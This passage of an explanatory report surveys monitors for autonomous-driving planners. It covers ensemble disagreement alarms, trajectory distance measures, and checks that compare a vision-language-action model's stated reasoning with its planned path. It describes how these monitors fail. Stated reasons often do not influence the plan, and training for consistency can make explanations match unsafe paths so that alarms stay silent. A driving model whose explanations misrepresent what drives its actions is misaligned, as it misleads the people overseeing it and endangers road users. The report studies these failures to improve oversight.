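The weak result may be partly due to how Xiong and colleagues built their ensembles. They retrained only the later parts of each planner and left the part that processes the camera images unchanged. The copies could therefore plan different paths around a van, but were unlikely to disagree about whether the van was there. A fully retrained ensemble might do better, but it would take much more computation.

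The failures were also different from those in the lane-keeping study. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, which also tested VAD on nuScenes, measured how unusual each scene was compared with the training data. That score was almost useless for predicting which plans would be far from the expert's path or hit another road user. Its AUROC was 50.0% for features from the front camera and 52.6% for the planner's overhead map of the scene. Ensembles are good at detecting unfamiliar scenes, but in these recordings bad plans were about as common in ordinary-looking scenes as in unusual ones.

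Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested their diffusion planner in the CARLA simulator. The planner draws 128 trajectories, each covering the next two seconds, and picks one to follow. It processes the sensor data only once, so the extra samples barely slow it down. It ran at 29.0 frames a second with 128 samples and 29.8 with one. The researchers calculated the variance of the 128 planned speeds and added a rule that made the car brake whenever the variance exceeded a threshold.

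On one set of routes, the rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. On a second set with denser traffic, it reduced collisions from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car completed less of its routes and its overall driving score fell slightly. With a lower threshold, which made the car brake more often, collisions on the busier routes did not fall. These changes are small and the test was noisy: the overall score had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points across 27 runs. The researchers also report that the variance exceeded the better threshold in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames, which is at most seven frames, and it is hard to see how so little braking could make much difference.

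Wintel and colleagues then examined the 100 moments with the highest variance. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other traffic, for example while changing lanes or crossing a junction. Seven of the 100 involved a collision, and another nine involved unsafe driving, such as cutting across traffic. High variance was therefore a good way to find complicated situations, but the other 84 moments involved neither a collision nor visibly unsafe driving.

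### Measuring the distance between trajectories

The designer has to align two trajectories before comparing them. Planners use different formats: VAD gives six points over three seconds, while the diffusion planner gives eight points over two. The comparison has to estimate both plans' positions at the same moments and stop where the shorter plan ends. Both plans also need the same starting point. If one plan is a tenth of a second older and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, ignoring the gap adds a metre of false disagreement. Xiong and colleagues found that planners also differed in how they expressed time and movement, so they had to check each format against recorded positions.

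The most common measure, average displacement, takes the distance between the two planned positions at each moment and averages it:

d = (1/T) × Σ ‖aₜ − bₜ‖

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two positions at moment t, and T is the number of moments. Final displacement uses only the last pair of positions. The designer can separate sideways gaps from differences in speed by measuring the gap parallel to the first path (along-track) and at right angles to it (cross-track).

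Other measures compare the shapes of the paths. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. It ignores when the car would reach each point. Fréchet distance is often explained as the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, if both may change speed but neither may go back. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* uses Chamfer and Fréchet distances to compare lane markings and centre lines, for which timing does not matter.

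The table applies these measures to the plans from the example of the dark patch on the road. The primary system continues straight at 10 metres per second, and the secondary system either swerves or slows to 8 metres per second.

| Measure | Swerve | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement | 1.2 m | 4.0 m |
| Final displacement | 2.1 m | 6.0 m |
| Final cross-track gap | 2.1 m | 0 m |
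| Final along-track gap | 0 m | 6.0 m |
| Chamfer distance | about 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| Fréchet distance | 2.1 m | 6.0 m |

A difference in speed between two planned trajectories can count as a larger disagreement than a sideways difference when measured by average displacement, but a smaller one when measured by Chamfer distance. Neither measure is wrong. If the danger is leaving the lane, the designer needs the cross-track (sideways) gap, and if it is hitting the car ahead, the along-track (forward) gap matters more.

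On real recordings, the choice of which gap to measure has a large effect. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* compared VAD's plans with an expert's driving and found that, after three seconds, 79.2% were more than a metre off along the track, but only 31.5% were more than a metre off to the side. An alarm with a one-metre threshold would therefore go off more than twice as often for the along-track gap as for the cross-track gap. The cross-track gap exceeded a metre in 24.7% of cases on nearly straight paths and in 52.5% on sharply curved ones.

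Distance from another path does not measure danger, so a monitor can be good at recognising unusual plans but mediocre at recognising dangerous ones. The same study checked whether VAD's planned path would bring the car within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian (12.8% of cases) or make it touch a road boundary that the expert avoided (15.3%). A small monitor that used the car's motion, driving command and planned path predicted a large average displacement with an AUROC of 92.4%, but its AUROC for passing too close to a road user was 70.3%.

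### When two safe plans disagree

An alarm based on the spread between models' planned paths can stop a car that is safe and miss one that is about to crash. Suppose three models each plan a path along a wide, empty road with a box in the middle. If two paths pass two metres to the left of the box and the third passes two metres to the right, all three are safe. Yet the left and right paths are four metres apart, more than the width of a typical lane, and the variance of the three sideways positions is about 3.6 square metres. If all three paths instead head almost straight for the box, ending 0.1 metres left of its centre, at its centre and 0.1 metres right, the variance is less than 0.01 square metres, even though the car would hit the box on any of them.

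If one plan passes a box on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging them would steer the car into the box. Researchers call such a choice multimodal, meaning the good answers form separate groups. Wintel and colleagues sometimes found several groups in the planned speeds and point out that the variance cannot capture them. They suggest counting the groups or using entropy, which measures how evenly the samples are spread over different options. These measures would show that the planner has two options, but not whether either is dangerous.

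Driving outputs may also disagree because a model lacks information about where the car is meant to go. The diffusion planner receives one target point at a time, and when its trajectory extended past that point, the samples spread out sideways. The researchers avoided the resulting false alarms by using only the near part of the plan. The network in the Tesla experiment received only video, so if Autopilot began a planned lane change, the network could easily have continued straight ahead, and the function would have counted a disagreement. Giving both models the same route and intended manoeuvre removes this source of error.

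If the secondary system produces many samples, the car can compare the primary plan with the closest sample instead of the average. Passing on the left then counts as agreement as long as some samples also do so. But a large set of samples may include a bad path that matches a bad primary plan. The designer could require a minimum share of samples to be near the primary plan, but would then have to decide how rare a safe choice may be before it causes an alarm.

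The secondary system would do better to check whether the primary plan is acceptable, even if it would have chosen another. In the example, it would check the left-hand path against its own estimate of where the box is and find no conflict. The collision vote by Xiong and colleagues is similar, although each copy judged only its own plan. The check still depends on detecting the box, and between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions in their four planners involved an object the planner had missed.

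Disagreement between two safe plans can also be dangerous if the car keeps switching between them. For example, it may be safe either to wait or to drive promptly through a gap in traffic, but starting and then hesitating may be unsafe. Wintel and colleagues show a case in which the samples differed in speed just before a collision during a lane change, and the planner randomly picked a poor one. A designer who filters out disagreements between safe plans therefore also needs to check that the car sticks to one of them.

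## Checking a planned path against the reason the model gives for it

A VLA model that writes a reason for its plan gives the car a second prediction without a second driving system. If the text reads "slow down for the red light" but the trajectory speeds up, at least one output is wrong. The designer can't directly measure the difference between a sentence and a list of positions, so they must first convert both to a common form.

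### From a sentence and a path to a verdict

The check begins by extracting the manoeuvre from the text. A dictionary can map phrases such as "move over" or "merge right" to fixed labels, but it fails on phrases it doesn't contain. A language model handles free text better but needs much more computation.

The monitor then describes the trajectory in similar terms. *Alpamayo-R1* defines 14 basic actions for this purpose, seven for speed (such as "gentle decelerate" and "stop") and seven for direction (such as "steer left" and "go straight"). Simple rules assign these actions ten times a second. A manoeuvre usually takes several actions. For example, a lane change to the left may consist of steering left, briefly steering right to straighten the car, and going straight.

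Finally, the monitor judges whether the two descriptions match. Yu and colleagues call a pair inconsistent if the trajectory contradicts the stated manoeuvre, leaves it out or differs materially from it. For example, if the stated manoeuvre is a complete stop, a trajectory that only slows the vehicle is inconsistent.

The car's motion alone is often not enough to tell whether a planned path matches the model's stated reason. Whether the car stops before a crosswalk depends on where the crosswalk is, and whether it moves left may depend on the shape of the road. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model's stated reasoning is to nudge left around a trash bin on a lane that bends right. Because the car follows the bend, its planned path ends 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line in the direction the car is facing. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car starts 0.96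 metres to the right and ends 0.54 metres to the left, so it moves left by 1.5 metres. The plan matches the stated reasoning, but a monitor without lane geometry would raise a false alarm.

To measure positions from the lane, the monitor has to know which lane the car is following. Yu and colleagues take every route that leads on from the car's position on a detailed map and calculate

E = e₀² + e₁² + … + e₆₄²

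where e₀ is the car's current sideways distance from the centre of the route and the other terms are the distances at the 64 planned positions. The monitor uses the route with the smallest E.

A possible weakness is that the monitor picks the route that best fits the plan, which may not be the intended route. If the plan wrongly follows an exit ramp, the ramp will fit best and the sideways distances will look normal. The monitor also receives the change of heading along the path and along the route, but these would match too, so it would have to find the error by comparing the turn with the text.

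### How well the monitors find mismatches

Yu and colleagues tested the check on DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each consisting of a stated reason and a trajectory. They produced the outputs in AlpaSim, a simulator that runs the model in 3D scenes reconstructed from real journeys.

A plan that matches its stated reason is not reassuring if the reason is mistaken, so annotators first judged the reasoning without using the trajectory. They accepted a text only if its claims about the scene were accurate, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre. Of the 150 texts, 100 passed, and 43 of the 50 that failed made claims the images did not support, such as treating a vehicle in the next lane as the one ahead.

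The model's reasoning was most reliable in routine driving. It passed in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The model's reasons are therefore least useful for checking a path in manoeuvres that involve other traffic most closely.

Among the 100 outputs with reliable reasoning, the annotators found 26 inconsistent trajectories. The researchers then compared three kinds of monitor. The rule-based monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases and requires action labels to match exactly. The ego-frame monitor gives the text and the planned positions relative to the car's starting direction to a judge, usually a language model. The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the positions relative to the lane. The judge scores consistency from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

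The four judges tested were Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open one; Claude Opus 5.5, a proprietary model; and Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

| Monitor | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 41% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Ego-frame | Qwen3.5-4B | 44% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Ego-frame | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 73% | 0.62 |
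| Ego-frame | Opus 5.5 | 55% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 43% | 81% | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 59% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 81% | 0.78 |
| Lane-aware | Opus 5.5 | 84% | 81% | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 51% | 88% | 0.65 |

Flagging every plan would give a precision of 26%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.41. The rule-based monitor has a lower F1 score than this, and the ego-frame monitors have only moderately higher ones. Lane geometry helped every judge, and the smallest language model with lane positions beat the strongest without them. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The lane-aware monitor removed false alarms on 21 different plans, and on 16 of those the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Some of the gain may come from the instructions, because Yu and colleagues also adapted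 the scoring guide and worked examples to the new data.

Some of the remaining errors come from reading the text too literally. For example, Qwen3.5-4B rejected a plan to "stop" because the car crept forward at a few centimetres per second. Others come from missing information about traffic. In one case, the stated reason for the plan was to keep distance from a slow vehicle, and the judge raised an alarm because the car sped up slightly. The annotators, who could see the gap, found the plan consistent and safe.

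The reliability of these scores depends on the labels. One annotator labelled most of the outputs, and a second independently labelled only ten. They agreed on the consistency and safety of all ten, but ten cases are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of around 80%. Yu and colleagues also chose the scenes for variety, so the 26% rate of inconsistency may not hold in ordinary driving. It also may not hold for Alpamayo 2 Super, the model's successor.

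### How well a mismatch finds dangerous plans

Nine plans were unsafe, including seven of the 26 inconsistent plans (27%) and two of the consistent ones (3%). If safety were unrelated to consistency, seven or more of the nine unsafe plans would be inconsistent only about once in a thousand tries, so the link is unlikely to be chance.

Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with two that don't use the model's stated reasoning. SelfOracle, which also appeared in the lane-keeping study, checks for unfamiliar camera images. The time-headway monitor raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. The results in the last column come from a separate set of 15 unsafe plans.

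| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) | Unsafe plans flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, other judges | 7 | 21–38 | 7–10 |
| Ego-frame, all judges | 5–6 | 28–44 | 7–9 |
| Rule-based | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| SelfOracle, two versions | 0–3 | 3–16 | 1–2 |

The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and raised 18 false alarms. Flagging the same number of plans (25) at random would catch two or three unsafe ones. The two unsafe plans the monitor missed matched the reasons given for them, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them. Yu and colleagues describe the other two monitors as simple reference points, so the comparison with them is less impressive than it looks. Checking the planned path against the predicted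 movements of other vehicles might do better.

To get more unsafe plans, the researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 through 117 hazardous or unusual scenes. They found 19 plans that seemed to combine reliable reasoning with an unsafe trajectory, and kept 15 after a second annotator reviewed them. Ten of the 15 were inconsistent. The monitors with a judge flagged six to nine of those ten, but lane geometry gave no clear advantage in these scenes. The annotators also agreed less often here, on 13 of 19 judgments about the reasoning and 14 of 18 about consistency. The false alarm rate can't be measured on this set because it contains no safe plans.

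Speed is a serious obstacle because Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new plan every tenth of a second. With Qwen3.5-4B, the lane-aware monitor typically took 30.5 seconds, far longer than the 6.4 seconds a plan covers. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it took 3.75 seconds, more than half the length of the plan. Only Jev 1.14 came close to keeping up, at 0.102 seconds, but it raised 38 false alarms on the 91 safe plans. These times exclude preparing the lane data. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge. The rule-based monitor took only 2 milliseconds but was the least useful in this study.

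They point out that a car may not need to check every plan, because consecutive plans overlap. They also found that changing the threshold or requiring repeated flags trades missed problems against false alarms. But they ran all the monitors on recorded outputs, so the experiment does not show whether acting on an alarm would have prevented a collision.

### Screening the reasoning automatically

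The monitors in this experiment received only reasoning that people had already approved, but a car has nobody to do that. This filtering excluded the 50 plans with unreliable reasoning, 8 of which were unsafe, almost as many as among the other 100.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a screening model called TRUST for this step. It receives the camera images and the words Alpamayo 1.5 has produced so far, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. The researchers trained it on 49,303 texts labelled by a large vision-language model. On 730 new texts, TRUST agreed with that model's verdict 88.9% of the time. It flagged 86.4% of the incorrect texts and 10.3% of the correct ones.

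At these rates, discarding every flagged text would cut the share of incorrect texts from 24% to about 5%, but it would also leave the car without usable reasoning for 29% of its plans. The real gain may be smaller, because a model labeled the texts rather than people. When Karnik and colleagues had a different model judge 100 of the scenes, TRUST caught 71.2% of the incorrect texts.

TRUST can also steer the text as the model writes it, by favouring words that it predicts will lead to correct reasoning. In 300 difficult simulated drives, this reduced the number with a collision from 46 to 32. Across all 888 drives, the number fell only from 144 to 136, because it rose from 98 to 104 in the 588 easier ones. Karnik and colleagues had picked the difficult drives because the unmodified model strayed far from the recorded path in them, and drives picked for a bad result tend to improve on any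 second attempt. This probably does not explain the whole improvement, because using TRUST only to choose the best of four finished texts left the number of drives with a collision at 46 in the same 300 drives.

### Watching for reasoning that changes when the image degrades

A different check compares the reasons the same model gives for clean and degraded versions of an image. If the reason changes, the plan may have changed as well. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this with Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They ran the model on the clean images and on eight degraded versions of each scene: four levels of random noise, two levels of artificial fog, one darkened and one brightened. This gave 15,968 pairs of clean and degraded outputs. They counted the reasoning as changed if even one word differed.

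The text changed in 34% of the pairs. In those pairs, the clean and degraded trajectories deviated by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres where the text stayed the same.

These figures are not distances between two cars on the road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the deviation as the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where d₁ to d₆₄ are the gaps at the 64 planned positions. If every gap were 1 metre, D would be 8 metres. Dividing by 8 therefore gives a typical gap per position, about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it did not.

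Other results in the paper confirm that the larger figures cannot be average gaps. The model's plans were on average 2.0 metres from the recorded path with clean images and about 2.1 metres with degraded ones. The two sets of plans can therefore be at most about 4.1 metres apart on average, but the reported deviations average 10.2 metres.

The ratio of 5.3 between the two groups still holds after this correction, but the definition of danger is weaker. The researchers counted a plan as unsafe if the deviation exceeded 5 metres, which they described as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. But a deviation of that size corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.6 metres. If the gap grew steadily along the path, it would reach about 1.1 metres at the end, which might be a sideways error or just a slightly different speed.

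With that cut-off, a change in the text worked as an alarm as follows.

| Degradation | Texts that changed | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Slight noise | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Brightened image | 31.9% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkened image | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| All eight conditions | 34.1% | 64.7% | 10.2% |

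The false alarm rate is the share of plans with a deviation of 5 metres or less whose text changed. The alarm worked best when the image was only slightly worse than normal. In severe noise it missed more than a third of the large deviations and raised false alarms on more than a quarter of the other plans. Nothing in the text indicated that visibility was reduced. In one case, the text changed from reasoning about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead to "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention."

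A plan can deviate a lot from the original without being worse. Darkening the image pushed 51.7% of plans past the 5-metre cut-off, yet the average distance from the human driver's recorded path grew by only 0.05 metres. Many of the new plans were evidently about as close to it as the old ones. The alarm mostly detects that the model has changed its plan, and both versions may be safe, as when two planners pass a box on different sides.

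Random sampling may also account for part of the link between text and path. The model draws random numbers to choose its words and then to generate its path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but a longer or shorter text can use more or fewer random numbers before the path begins. A changed text could then alter the path even if the image had no further effect. Repeated runs on the same clean image with different seeds would show how large this effect is, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj report none.

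A car cannot run this exact check on the road. The experiment compares the model's text for a foggy image with its text for the same scene without fog, and a car driving in fog has only the foggy image.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing the reasoning from one frame to the next. An abrupt change in the text without a matching change in the scene might reveal a problem. But the car would need another way to know that the scene had not changed, and the comparison could miss fog that thickens slowly, because it would affect neighbouring frames almost equally. They also suggest training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the text alone, or disturbing the current image further to see whether the reasoning stays the same. They have not tested any of these methods on a moving car or in a simulator where the plan affects what the camera sees next.

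### Training the two outputs to agree

Developers can also try to prevent mismatches. A VLA model usually starts training by imitating examples that pair a reason with a human driver's path. Nothing in this training specifically penalises a contradiction between the two, so the model can learn to produce plausible reasons and paths without learning to make them match.

*Alpamayo-R1* adds a reward for consistency in a later stage of reinforcement learning. Software translates the trajectory into the 14 basic actions, extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares the two by rule. The model gets 1 point if both speed and direction match, and 0 otherwise. It also gets 0 if the software cannot interpret the text, which presumably encourages standard phrases. Other rewards cover the quality of the reasoning, how smooth the trajectory is, how close it is to a human driver's path and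 whether it avoids collisions. According to NVIDIA's summary of *Alpamayo-R1*, this stage improved consistency by 37%.

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency between the model's stated direction and its planned path as the only measure of driving behaviour in the reward. The model handles roadworks, where cones and barriers override the lane markings. After its reasoning, it outputs one of five direction labels, from "sharp steer left" to "sharp steer right". A rule then assigns a direction to the planned path based on its average curvature. The model gets 1 point if the two directions match exactly, half a point if they are to the same side but differ in sharpness, and nothing otherwise.

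This reward raised agreement between label and path from 80.2% to 100% on 2,032 test images. The share of paths that ran into an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%, and the paths also came slightly closer to those of human drivers. Training for agreement therefore seems to have improved the driving rather than just teaching the model to relabel the same paths.

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) builds the link between the stated reason and the planned path into the model's design. Its language component produces a "commitment", which consists of one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as a final speed of 4 metres per second. The planner receives the commitment directly and must produce a trajectory that carries it out.

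The planner could still learn to ignore the commitment, because each recorded scene contains only one human decision and the planner can imitate the driver from the images alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore create alternative trajectories for the same scene by changing the speed along the recorded path, and discard those that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules. During training, the planner receives the same scene with different commitments and has to produce a different trajectory for each.

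In simulated driving on ten routes, Commit2Drive's planned trajectory disagreed with its decision in 1.8% of frames. MindDrive, the earlier model it builds on, had a disagreement rate of 80.1% on the same routes and 83.5% on a larger set. When the researchers forced a different decision on Commit2Drive, the trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive.

The very high figure for MindDrive is partly due to how the researchers translated its decisions. They counted "maintain moderate speed" as keeping the current speed, but a slow-moving car has to accelerate to reach a moderate speed. In 63% of frames, MindDrive's decision was to maintain a speed and its plan was to accelerate, and some of these may not be real contradictions. When the researchers compared only whether the decision and the plan had the car yield, by slowing or stopping, the two disagreed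 in 19.8% of frames.

Even in Commit2Drive, the stated decision differed from what the car did over the next few seconds in 52.4% of frames. The car makes a new plan at every step and may replace a decision before carrying it out. A monitor that compares each decision only with the plan made at the same moment would not detect a car that keeps changing its decision. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their training encourages agreement but does not guarantee it. A fixed rule can derive the decision from any trajectory, so a car could check for the remaining violations with little computation, though their experiments did not include such a check.

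### What agreement does to the alarm

Training can make a disagreement signal useless as a warning even when it improves the driving, as it did with the roadworks model. After training, the model's direction labels and paths agreed on every test image, but about 143 of the 2,032 paths still hit an obstacle. A monitor using the same rule would have raised no alarms and missed all 143.

It is unsurprising that the rule gave no warning, because it ignores speed and checks the path only against the label, not the longer explanation before it. A model that labels its path "go straight" and drives straight into a barrier would pass this check.

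A planner that follows the language component closely can also create a common-cause failure, because a wrong decision then produces a wrong trajectory that matches it. Zhang and colleagues report figures consistent with this concern. Given the correct commitment, Commit2Drive's planned trajectories led to a collision in 0.50% of test frames. The rate was 1.31% when an earlier version of its language component chose the commitments. A version trained without the alternative trajectories often departed from its commitments, and its rate rose only from 1.08% to 1.16%. The planner that followed commitments more closely therefore did better when they were correct and slightly worse when the model chose them, though the latter difference is small and the other version was trained only once.

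On the other hand, disagreement is not worth preserving if it is unrelated to bad driving. In recorded test drives, MindDrive's language decision conflicted with its trajectory in 66.4% of frames. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the human driver's decision and found that only the language decision was wrong in 71% of the conflicts, and only the trajectory in 13%. Both must have been wrong in the other 16%, so the trajectory was wrong in 29% of the conflicts. It was also wrong in 29% of all frames, which means a plan was no more likely to be faulty when there was a conflict. Removing such conflicts would therefore not remove any useful warning signal.

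The results for Alpamayo 1.5 suggest that useful disagreements can remain despite a consistency reward. The first model in its family was trained with that reward, but Yu and colleagues still found mismatches in 26 of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 plans with reliable reasoning, including most of the unsafe plans. The lane-aware monitor found most of these mismatches, but their rule-based monitor, modelled on the reward in *Alpamayo-R1*, found few. A check seems more likely to remain useful if it uses information that the training reward did not, such as lane geometry or the distance to other vehicles.

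A direct test would count how many of a model's unsafe plans the same monitor catches before and after consistency training, but none of these studies ran one. Without such a test, a falling rate of disagreement could mean either that the model is making fewer errors or that its explanations now match its errors. A developer who uses consistency as a training reward therefore needs to measure collisions separately and cannot treat the absence of alarms as evidence of safety.

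## Finding out whether the explanation is a sound basis for a check

A driving model can produce a sensible reason and a matching path without using the reason to choose the path. Before relying on a comparison between the two, an assessor needs to know whether the stated reason is true of the scene, whether it matches the path and whether it influences the path. A reason can have some of these properties without the others.

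| What happens | True? | Matches? | Influences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light is red and the text is "slow down for the red light", but the planner ignores the text and speeds up | Yes | No | No |
| The light is green, the text is the same, and the car slows because of the text | No | Yes | Yes |
| The light is red and the car slows as stated, but only because the lorry is braking | Yes | Yes | No |
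| The light is red and the text is "stop", which makes the car slow down but not stop | Yes | No | Yes |

People can judge truth and match by looking at the scene, the text and the path, but they can't judge influence, which is central to faithfulness, from a single output. When the car copies the braking lorry, the output looks right, and the problem appears only at a red light with no lorry ahead.

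### Scoring 300 explanations

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random seed. In 88 scenes, the three explanations were not all the same. Some of the differences may be only in wording, but a monitor on the road gets just one of the explanations the model might have produced. The result also strengthens the suspicion that chance caused some of the changed texts in the degraded-image study.

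The researchers then scored the explanations with keyword matching. Their software searched each text for ten kinds of object and ten kinds of action, and compared the objects with automatic labels of the scene:

entity fidelity = (objects both named and present) ÷ (objects named, relevant or both)

The action score was 1 if the path carried out the named action and 0 if it did not. Over the 282 runs with labelled obstacles, the average score was 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. The main result, an overall fidelity of 42.5%, is the mean of the two.

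The object score penalises short explanations. Alpamayo-R1 gives one sentence about the cause of its decision rather than a list of everything in view. If it correctly names the vehicle ahead in a scene that also contains a pedestrian on the pavement and a car in the next lane, it scores only one-third. Pedestrians counted as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, so the model could be marked as missing someone walking away behind the car. The 94 reported missed pedestrians equal a third of the 282 runs, so one person may count up to three times.

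The rule for vehicles ahead was too lenient. It accepted any vehicle in front and less than 4 metres to either side, which usually includes a car in the middle of the next lane. The model's claims about a lead vehicle passed 98.1% of the time, but the rule could not detect when the model mistook a vehicle in the next lane for the one ahead, which is one of the mistakes that Yu and colleagues found.

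The action rules have similar problems. When the stated action was to stop, the path failed the test in 37.9% of cases. To pass, the planned speed had to fall below 0.5 metres per second by the end of the path, 6.4 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared for a distant red light needs ten seconds to stop. Its plan would fail even though the car was doing what the text described. Some of the 37.9% are probably real contradictions, but the rule cannot distinguish them from stops that would happen after the end of the plan.

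The summary figures are also hard to reconcile. Mayumu and colleagues report a mean consistency of 48.3% between text and path, but their rates for individual manoeuvres are all higher: 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for slowing, and 100% for both keeping the lane and nudging sideways. They class 160 of the 300 runs (53.3%) as having low consistency but count only 78 mismatches, so at least 82 of the low scores must have a cause other than a mismatch. The software may have given a low score whenever it found no action keyword.

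Despite these flaws, the scores were related to driving accuracy. Paths were on average 1.69 metres from the recorded one when fidelity was at least 50%, and 2.28 metres when it was lower. Busy scenes may explain part of this gap, because they contain more objects to leave out and are harder to drive through.

### When the path changes but the text does not

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of each image, then compared the new outputs with the originals. They obtained 265 usable results.

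| | Path changed | Path unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 221 | 5 |
| Text unchanged | 38 | 1 |

In 38 cases (14.3%), the path changed but the text stayed the same. Mayumu and colleagues call these silent failures and consider them the most dangerous group. A monitor that receives only the text cannot detect them, because its input is the same before and after the change.

A monitor that compares the text with the path has a better chance, because the new path may contradict the old text. But many explanations fit a wide range of paths. If the text is "keep lane", both a path down the middle of the lane and one that passes very close to a parked car may match.

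It is unknown how many of the 38 changes were dangerous. The researchers do not report how far a path had to move to count as changed, or how often the path changed between repeated runs on a clear image. The model samples its paths at random, so some would have changed anyway.

The rest of the table doesn't support a text-based alarm either. The text changed in 85% of the cases where the path changed, but also in five of the six where the path did not. Six cases are too few to measure a false alarm rate, but these results give no sign that text changes distinguished changed paths from unchanged ones.

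Mayumu and colleagues label the 221 cases in which both outputs changed as "faithful". That is too generous, because blurring an image can alter the text and the path separately. Their mathematical definition of a faithful model has a related problem. It requires

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

where R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the input. The expression measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the trajectory once the input is known. If a model draws different explanations for the same scene and each one steers the path, knowing the explanation does help, and the value is above zero. A model that produced its text and path separately would meet the condition perfectly. To detect influence, an experimenter has to keep the images the same and change the text.

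### Replacing the text

An earlier approach, used by Song, Huai and colleagues in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), was to train one model with reasoning and another without, using about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's recent motion and its route lowered them a lot. A model trained with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as one that had both. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training. One explanation, from the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), is that a model may learn to go straight from images to a path because this is easier than producing a text and then following it.

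In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing separately trained models does not show whether a given trained model depends on its text. Two teams have tested this directly by replacing the text inside a model just before it plans the path.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did so in *VLADriveBench*, using the driving simulator CARLA and three models, including ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. As a control, they took out the model's own text and put it back by the same method. The planned path changed by at most 2 millimetres, so the replacement method itself had almost no effect on it.

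Before replacing anything, the researchers measured how often the stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down matched the car's planned speed. ORION did best, with a match rate of 74% to 100% depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5 ranged from 13% to 100%. Its lowest rate came 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, partly because the model had braked early and the car was already crawling while the stated intention was still to slow down.

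ORION's text would seem the better basis for a check if we judged by match alone. On an empty city street, replacing the text had these effects on how far ahead the planned path reached after three seconds.

| Text given to ORION | Change in forward distance |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |
| Accelerate | +0.17 m |
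| A text ORION had produced at a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |

ORION planned to go faster when the text described a pedestrian in its lane. When the car drove with that text throughout, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. The text that did slow the car contained a recommendation to maintain speed, and it slowed the car just as much with its words in random order. The text therefore affected the path through something other than its meaning. ORION's text and path usually match because both respond to the same images.

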